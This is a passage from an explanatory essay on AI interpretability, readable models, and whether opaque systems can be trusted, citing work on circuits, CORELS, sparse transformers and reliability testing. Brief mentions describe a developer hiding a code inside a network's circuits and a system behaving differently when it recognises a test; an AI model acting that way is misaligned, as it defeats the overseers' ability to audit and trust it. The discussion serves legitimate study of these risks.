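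Stricter tests reveal the mistake here. We could require the remaining neurons to give exactly the original output, which neither pair does. We could also require the lamp to fail when we remove the supposed circuit, and it doesn't. No such test settles every case, though. The network in an earlier section that added three numbers at once passed every swap test for computing (a + b) + c, and also every one for computing a + (b + c).

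This matters most when two accounts give different predictions about a change that could occur in use, such as a broken neuron, because researchers then need to test that change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues did compare two formulas, but researchers can only choose among explanations that someone has thought of.

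### When the search could take forever

Finding even one circuit can be very hard. Suppose we want the smallest set of neurons that can do a network's job by itself. A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible sets, which is too many to try. Cleverer methods won't always be fast enough either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, any method for solving these problems will take impractically long on some large networks.

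But a worst-case result applies to the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Nanda and colleagues found the relevant parts of their network by noticing wave patterns, without searching through sets of neurons. People also don't usually need the smallest possible circuit, since a slightly larger one may explain the computation just as well.

Recovering a network's computation may be feasible in practice even if it is intractable in the worst case, as training is. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding the right weights for a network of just three neurons is intractable in the worst case as the number of inputs grows. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights because they accept good weights rather than the best ones, and because real data are rarely the worst case.

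The precedent is less reassuring if someone has a reason to make a network hard to read. Most numbers have a small factor that anyone can find, but internet security depends on numbers deliberately chosen to be hard to factor. A developer who wanted to hide something like the ten-digit code in a network could likewise try to make the circuit hard to find. Experiments can test whether circuits in ordinary networks are easy enough to find, and so far the answer seems to vary from prompt to prompt.

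### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Those who pursue ambitious interpretability aim to reverse engineer an entire language model completely, producing something like the account of modular addition. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability aim for partial tools and judge them by how well they solve particular problems. In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was taking the pragmatic approach. Nanda, who leads that team, worked out the addition network and is one of the best-known advocates of partial tools.

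The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. A graph can look convincing and still describe the model poorly. A team trying to detect harmful requests can count the ones its tool misses and compare the tool with a simpler one, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples. As the previous section described, Shone and Dunlap's selected neurons usually did worse than the simpler tool. A team whose goal was to understand the neurons might never have made that comparison. Companies are also releasing models now, and a partial tool that catches some failures this year may be worth more than a complete explanation that arrives after the model has gone out of use.

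The best argument for the ambitious approach is that a partial explanation may leave out the part of a network that a rare, dangerous behaviour depends on. A tool tuned on known failures may miss a new kind, and researchers would have no examples with which to measure how often it does. People could trust Dijkstra's multiplying circuit on untried numbers only because someone knew how all of it worked.

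This argument makes a strong case about what a guarantee requires, but it doesn't show that anyone can get one. Recovering the addition network's computation took a great deal of manual work, and researchers were still debating its middle step almost three years later. Pragmatists can accept that partial tools give no guarantee and reply that no one currently offers anything better. The case for continuing ambitious work is then that its by-products may be useful before it is finished, much as Watt's measurements improved the steam engine long before Carnot's theory.

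Barez and colleagues place both among six research orientations:

| Orientation | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety, with measurable tasks as a guide | A detector for harmful requests |
| Ambitious | Understand the complete mechanism | The account of modular addition |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | The gradual growth of a circuit before grokking |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing a strange answer back to its origins |
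| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | A model's report on its own activations |
| Automated | Use automation to make discoveries on a larger scale | AI agents that write descriptions of neurons |

A team can combine these approaches, and ambitious interpretability may require it. Large models use too many neurons per token for people to examine by hand, so other AI systems will have to do most of the analysis. This could leave people relying on one model they don't understand to explain another. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for such automation and ways to combine it with human analysis.

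## Can an opaque model be replaced by one that people understand?

Interpretability researchers usually start with an already trained network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, such as whether to grant bail, developers should train a model that people can understand from the start. She objects to the common practice of keeping the black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it.

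Rudin points out that a second model built to explain a black box can't match it everywhere, because then people could use the second model instead. If the two agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even a model that gives the same results may reach them for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, with a formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can approximate a program that doesn't. Her reply doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since a program can treat groups unequally without using race.

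### Three rules instead of 130 answers

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
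3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS counts this as three rules and a default. It looks for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. CORELS can't try every possible list because there are far too many, so it uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing each one. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

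Rudin reports that the rules raise false alarms and fail to predict arrests at rates similar to COMPAS's. Neither is very accurate. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, compared with about 67% for a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions.

The short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who reads the three rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also ignores it, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

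But COMPAS is a weak test of this argument. Experts designed it by hand, and it is secret rather than complicated, so three rules that match COMPAS might not match a neural network. Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models were as accurate as the black boxes. In her earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

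### Many equally accurate models

Rudin explains these results with what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model f whose error is nearly as low as that of the best model f*:

$$R = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Suppose a model predicts whether defendants will be arrested again and is correct for 650 out of 1,000. Its margin of error is about three percentage points, so a model that is correct for 630 may be just as good. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on things the records leave out, such as whether he finds a job, so many different models may fall within that margin. Rudin argues that a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes a simple one.

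Even a large set of accurate models may not include one that people can understand. Two language models trained from different random starting weights end up as different networks that predict text about equally well. An enormous number of accurate language models are therefore possible, but nobody has found one that people can understand.

Models in the set can also make different predictions about the same person. Two models that are each wrong about 35 people in a hundred could differ on as many as 70 of the hundred, if they are never wrong about the same person. Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets experts choose a model that makes sense to them. But a defendant might object that his bail shouldn't depend on which of several equally accurate models an expert happened to prefer.

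According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. This would rule out almost every black box, partly because the proof is hard to give. CORELS can prove that no other list of rules scores better, but it can't prove that every other kind of readable model would do worse. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so they would at least have to try one.

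### How asthma came to look protective

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the care that lowered it. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned.

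Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and a model that adds up a separate score for each fact about a patient, plus scores for some pairs of facts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here p is the patient's chance of dying, and each f is a curve or surface whose shape comes from the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see where the risk starts to climb. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect this way, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model gave the patient who died a higher risk about 86% of the time, slightly more often than a forest of decision trees did.

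A doctor can remove the asthma effect by setting its score to zero, without retraining the model. But zero is still wrong, because it treats asthma as harmless. The right score would reflect the risk to asthma patients without intensive care, and the records contain few who went without it. Nothing in the model showed that the pattern was dangerous, either. Someone who could read the curve but knew nothing about how hospitals treat asthma might have taken it for a medical discovery.

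### When the data are not a table

Asthma was easy to find because it had its own column in the records. An X-ray image has only pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how risk changes with the brightness of one pixel. Rudin mentions another pneumonia model, a neural network for X-rays, that responded to the word "portable" on some images, which describes the X-ray equipment.

Rudin and her colleagues build image-classifying networks that compare parts of a picture with examples. During training, a network for bird species picks out typical patches from the training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble these patches and adds up the evidence for each species. The patches are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterward. Rudin reports that these networks are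 about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

People still can't see which features the network uses to measure resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that changes people hardly notice, such as those from compressing an image file, could alter which patches the network rated as similar. A birdwatcher who sees two throats side by side may assume the network matched their colour when it matched something else.

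Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones on tables of data, too. *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on 51 tables. Boosted trees (long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before) and neural networks did best, while linear models, which resemble the five-term loan score, ranked near the bottom. But a lender can't work out from this ranking how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model on its own data. On FICO's data, the loss seems to have been almost zero.

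The gap is far wider for language. No list of rules or sum of curves can hold a conversation, so researchers who want a language model that people can understand have tried to simplify the neural network itself.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer and fewer as training went on. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

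The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

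One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, single or double.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

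Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two brackets. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the explanation predicts that the model will wrongly use only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this previously unnoticed mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, which nobody had simplified.

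A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most advanced ones, and they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-3. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several parts of the model that also had other functions.

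Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two models together, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. They suggest building bridges for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

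A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and the zeros need no explanation. People could not interpret a similar share of the weights in an ordinary dense model used for comparison.

Removing weights is one of several ways to build a network that people can read. Barez and colleagues also list training that limits the number of active features or the attention between tokens, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight. Researchers can plot the curve, and if it looks like a sine wave or a parabola, they can replace it with that formula.

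### Turning a network into a formula

A formula can sometimes replace the whole network. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas from operations such as adding, dividing and squaring. It keeps the formulas that fit best, varies them and tries again, penalising long ones.

Suppose a network has learned to estimate the pull between two bodies, and its estimates at distances of 1, 2 and 4 are 12.1, 2.9 and 0.76. The formula 12/r fits poorly, since it gives 12, 6 and 3. The formula 12/r² gives 12, 3 and 0.75, which is close. A longer formula could match all three estimates exactly, but it would probably be fitting the network's small errors, so the program chooses 12/r².

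Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did this with the real solar system. They trained a network on about 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. One part of the network learned a force between each pair of bodies, and training also gave every body an adjustable mass. Symbolic regression then turned the learned force into Newton's law of gravitation:

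$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Lemos and colleagues did not give the network the masses or the constant G. When they replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, they got better estimates.

But the researchers had built a good deal of physics into the network. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, and that they don't depend on where the pair is or which way it faces. They also assumed Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (the two bodies pull on each other equally hard). Only the way the force depends on mass and distance remained to be discovered. Without these assumptions, the network might have predicted the orbits equally well with nothing inside it that corresponded to a force.

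Lemos and colleagues also knew in advance which answer they hoped to find. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) ran a better test of whether the method can find something new, applying it to a simulation of dark matter. They found a formula that cosmologists didn't have, which uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. The formula did better than the original network on cases unlike the training data.

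The method works only if a short formula exists. Physicists have good reason to expect one for gravity, but there is no similar reason to expect one for which word comes next in a conversation. A formula extracted this way also describes planets rather than the network's neurons, so someone who wanted to know how the network computed the force would still have to examine its internal workings.

### Teaching grandmasters

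People may also learn something from an opaque model without replacing it. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that strong players lacked, and to teach those ideas to the players.

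The researchers first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the directions that seemed more typical of its games than of human games. To test whether the idea each direction represented could be taught, they trained a weaker network on examples of it. The idea counted as teachable if the weaker network began to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. Взгляд's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, also describes this test.

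Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. They were not given a description of the ideas in words, because nobody had one. All four did better on the new puzzles.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, in which Huckins finds some explicit understanding in the players' comments but thinks it is difficult to evaluate how complete it was. With four players, it is also hard to tell whether the ideas or the practice helped them. A grandmaster who noticed that AlphaZero often gives up pieces for a long-term advantage might try such moves more often and score better without having grasped any particular idea. Researchers could test this by giving other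 players equally strange puzzles based on unrelated ideas.

Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, took the approach from teaching, where a pupil learns best from problems slightly too hard to solve alone. She doesn't expect it to transfer easily to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A scientist who could solve problems but not explain the method to colleagues would also probably be dissatisfied.

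### A detector that works for unknown reasons

The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen already has a solution of this kind. His program Urania designs improvements to LIGO, the American detector that uses lasers to measure gravitational waves. According to t3n's *Das große Problem mit KI-Entdeckungen*, one design sends part of the laser light back towards its source, so that some of it goes round in a circle. Krenn's team checked by hand that this makes the detector more sensitive, but they do not know which physical effect is responsible.

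A more readable program would not necessarily help, because the design itself is what puzzles physicists. They can see every mirror and follow every line of the calculation, much as engineers can follow every multiplication in a neural network. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* separates this difficulty from interpretability, because people might one day understand the inner workings of AI systems and still not understand the discoveries they make. The essay compares such discoveries with metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors still can't fully explain after some 70 years of use. But people chose and ran the experiments that led to metformin, so they knew how they had found it.

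Krenn expects computers to produce more solutions that physicists can't understand, a prospect he calls a "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can follow. According to detektor.fm's *Forschung mit KI*, he distinguishes between AI as an instrument like a microscope, as a source of inspiration, and as an agent of understanding. A system that could teach physicists why the detector works would be an agent of understanding.

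An astronomer might be content with a more sensitive detector, since she can measure whether it picks up fainter signals. Krenn's colleagues have a practical reason to understand the effect that improves the detector, because until they do, they can't say which other instruments could use it or which small change in construction would make it disappear.

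## Can a process be trusted without being understood?

People rely on many things besides Krenn's detector without understanding them, usually because they have good evidence that these things work. They need more evidence when failures must be rarer, and the evidence is weaker if future cases will differ from the ones already checked.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance, as Annette Baier did in 1986. Someone who relies on a stool is disappointed if it collapses, while someone who trusts a friend with a secret is betrayed if the friend passes it on. By Baier's standard, people can rely on a neural network but can't trust it, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

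Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, still speak of trust in AI, because users tend to treat AI systems as if they had intentions. On their definition, a person trusts a model if she believes it can keep to a "contract", meaning the behaviour she is counting on, and accepts the risk that it won't. A loan officer may trust a model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants of different races equally. If she has nothing at stake, she isn't trusting the model, because she isn't accepting any risk.

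Trust in a model is warranted if the model's real ability causes it. We could check this by secretly making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. A doctor who trusts a model because of its elegant display would still trust it after it got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of international experts agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI.

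A patient's trust in a doctor may be warranted because he finds her reasoning sound, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic trust. People usually have to judge an opaque model by its record.

### Justified by a track record

Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the result of a computation even if nobody can follow its steps. They adapt a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. On Durán and Formanek's view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results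 most of the time. Durán and Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021).

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons, and they list four sources:

- Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate the results against measurements.
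- They can compare differently built models. One team simulated the spread of a flu-like illness both with a model of individual people and with a model that divides the population into cells on a map.
- They can look at how often similar methods have succeeded and failed before.
- They can ask experts, although expert judgement is weak evidence by itself.

Each source needs its own support. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents, so a faulty random-number generator would spoil its results. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

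Verification is also harder for a trained network than for a simulation. A programmer can test a simulation on a case whose equations have a known solution, but nobody has equations for what a chatbot should answer. For a network, the argument from reliability therefore depends more on comparing outputs with the world.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments they don't fully understand. They used aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it works. London concludes that putting explanations ahead of accuracy could harm patients, and that people should carefully validate each system for a specific task. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted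 clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a similar argument, that uncertainty is the rule in medicine.

A plausible mechanism can be worse than none. Some heart attack survivors have irregular heartbeats that predict sudden death. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, so they expected the drugs to save lives. In 1991 Echt and colleagues reported that 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs in a randomised trial had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors could learn from the trial that they were mistaken without first working out what was wrong with the theory.

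But a drug trial measures what happens when doctors use the drug, while most tests of a model measure only whether its predictions match existing records. The pneumonia models described earlier predicted deaths well, yet a hospital that acted on their predictions would have sent asthma patients home. To get evidence like a drug trial's, researchers would have to give the model to some doctors at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. London's argument for using an opaque model is stronger when the model has passed such a trial than when it has only scored well on old records.

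### Which cases, whose errors and what cost?

A model's reliability varies with the cases it is used on. Sullivan notes that the melanoma classifier is accurate only on white skin, so a patient needs to know how reliable it is for people like her. But she resembles other people in many ways, including her age, skin and medical history, and testers can't examine every combination. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, object that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough to trust a model.

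Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in US police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested asking the drivers instead, or having someone else judge from the driving licence photograph. The choice of method could change whether the data show bias, and further testing cannot settle which one to use.

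The acceptable number of errors depends on what they cost. Suppose that acting on a correct result brings a benefit B, acting on a wrong one does harm C, and the model is wrong with probability p. Acting on its results is worthwhile on average only if

$$(1-p)B > pC, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+C}$$

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct result does good, the model must be wrong less than 10% of the time to do more good than harm. If an error does 999 times as much harm, the limit is 0.1%. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting a claim inductive risk, and it is why Sullivan demands more evidence about the face classifier than about the melanoma classifier. The face classifier was supposed to read sexual orientation from facial shape, but researchers who examined it more closely found that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle.

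Her argument is about using models to explain the world, however, and she allows that people may need less transparency when they only use a model's results, even in some high-stakes settings. Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. A reliable program may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has a tumour, but the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to operate.

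Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists in large teams have to trust their colleagues not to falsify results or work carelessly, because they can't check all of one another's work. They can also rely on a complicated instrument, as long as someone understands it and takes responsibility for it. There may be no one who understands a trained network in this way, so Koskinen calls reliance on one "blind". The word seems too strong for a network that colleagues have tested well. They can take responsibility for the tests, and for the decision to use the network, even if they can't explain how it works.

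### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world so that they work like one Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Many different pictures fit such sparse data, so the astronomers use several algorithms that fill the gaps in different ways, and trust the features the algorithms agree on. Most of the pictures of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, contained a ring. The astronomers did not trust the bright spots on the ring because their positions changed from one method to another.

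Neural networks could help the team with its backlog of data, and Doboszewski and Elder would accept even completely opaque ones under certain conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. If they use it beyond that domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

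One of their examples is a search for asteroids in photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network that then searched the whole archive. It marked 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third went unconfirmed, and the final list is trustworthy mainly because people checked it. But checking the marked trails couldn't show how many the network had missed.

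Doboszewski and Elder are more cautious about PRIMO, a program that roughly doubled the sharpness of a picture of another black hole, M87*. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine details usually go with coarse ones, so it can fill in details too small for the telescope to resolve. No independent method can confirm those details yet. Comparing PRIMO's picture with earlier ones is also a weak check, because the simulations PRIMO learned from assume a black hole mass that came partly from the same observations.

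Simulations can be opaque even when they involve no machine learning. Astronomers use large simulations of hot gas to interpret the images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, and they compared these simulations with eleven observed facts about it. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The physics in the simulations may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault. The checks showed that something was wrong, but the astronomers would need to understand the simulations better to know what to change.

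A mistaken picture of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. Doboszewski and Elder see good reasons to prefer readable models for prison sentencing, where a defendant may have a right to know why a court decided as it did.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. We can calculate how much testing it would take to show this.

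Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest p for which the luck would not be too surprising, we can set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

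So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take about 340 years.

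Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing can't establish the failure rates that such systems require. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who at first considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system this chance of surviving another s hours:

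$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours in a test without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only one half, and the chance that it will run a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone much more confident than this must have a reason other than the test, such as knowledge of the design.

Most uses of AI don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Software is also easy to copy, so a company with enough computers could run three billion prompts through a language model in days. Judging the answers is harder. At one minute per answer, it would take 25,000 person-years, counting 2,000 working hours per year. A program could grade the answers instead, but if it missed half of all failures, the bound would double to 6/n.

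### What the arithmetic assumes

The bound of 3/n holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the system stays the same. After a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If programmers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The same is true when a company updates a model.

The testers must also report every test. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a company tests twenty such models, the chance that at least one gets through without a failure is about 63%. Someone who saw only that model's results would wrongly conclude that the company had an unusually reliable model.

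Above all, the trials must come from the same distribution as the cases in later use. Suppose that a skin classifier makes no errors on 3,000 patients, only three of whom have dark skin. For patients in general, the bound on its error rate is 0.1%. For patients with dark skin, solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives a bound of 63%. If the clinic opens a branch where half the patients have dark skin, the classifier could be wrong about almost a third of the branch's patients despite making no errors in the trials.

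Such a shift can also be invisible to people. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its simulated universe contained. It was accurate to within about 10% on galaxies from the set of simulations it was trained on, but it failed on galaxies from another set. Researchers can't easily tell what differed between the two sets, because they don't know which patterns the network had learned.

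Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, traces many such failures to shortcuts, in which a network predicts well from features that have little to do with the subject. One example is the X-ray network that responded to the word "portable", which can stay reliable only as long as hospitals label their images in the same way. Testing on images from several hospitals can expose such a shortcut, but only if the hospitals differ in the right way. A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the assumption even more directly.

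### What engineers add to testing

Testing alone could not have established the failure rates of the computers that airliners fly with, so engineers also use what they know about how the computers are built. Dijkstra used a multiplying circuit to show how knowledge of a structure can justify claims about untried cases. In the most critical flight software, engineers have to trace each line of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise every decision in the program. This removes many ways of failing that random tests might never have found, though it doesn't yield a failure rate. Engineers can run every neuron in a neural network and still not know which requirement any of them serves.

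Redundancy gets around the arithmetic only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose a system has three computers, each of which fails once in a thousand hours. Engineers could test each one thoroughly in a few thousand hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if 1% of failures have a common cause that stops all three, the system will fail about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

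Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran a million test cases on each. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of these, far more than if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Language models trained on much of the same text may have even more errors in common, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. For the same reason, Doboszewski and Elder insist that researchers demonstrate the independence of their methods.

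Engineers can also limit what an unreliable part can do. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a system in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over if a complex one leads the system towards danger. For example, a learned model might recommend doses for an insulin pump while a few lines of ordinary code reject any dose above a fixed maximum. To be sure that the pump never exceeds the maximum, engineers need to understand only those few lines and the hardware that carries them out. The limit doesn't help a patient who needs more insulin than the model recommends, so the model still has to be reasonably reliable within the permitted range.

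This works well when someone can state the danger as a number. It is much harder with a language model that gives medical or legal advice, because no short program can recognise every harmful sentence. A company can still restrict such a model's access to bank accounts or require a person to approve its actions, but the approval adds little protection if the person can't tell a good action from a bad one.

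### Do people know their own reasons?

People trust doctors, judges and drivers without understanding their brains. Psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own decisions are often wrong, which weakens the objection that a person, unlike a neural network, can explain her decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers' choices depended strongly on position:

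| Position, from left to right | Share of shoppers who chose it |
|---|---|
| First | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Fourth | 40% |

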